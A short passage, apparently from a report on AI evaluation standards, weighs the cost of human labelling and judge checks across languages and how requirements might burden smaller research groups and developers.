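Cost remains a serious objection even to a standard that covers only procedure. At five minutes each, the 2,400 human labels would take 200 hours, much of it from experts who can read Hindi or Japanese. Google could easily manage this, but it would be a lot of work for a university group or a small developer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the resources needed to follow their recommendations could worsen inequalities between researchers.

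Publishing empty cells would help smaller laboratories, because a group that could afford only three combinations could test those properly and mark the other 69 as untested. Public institutes could also supply translated requests and pay for some of the judge checks. But the error rates measured in those checks may not hold for a new model that writes differently, so every developer would still have to run some checks itself. If regulators or large customers required all 12 combinations before a product goes on sale, the cost would fall hardest on developers with the least money.
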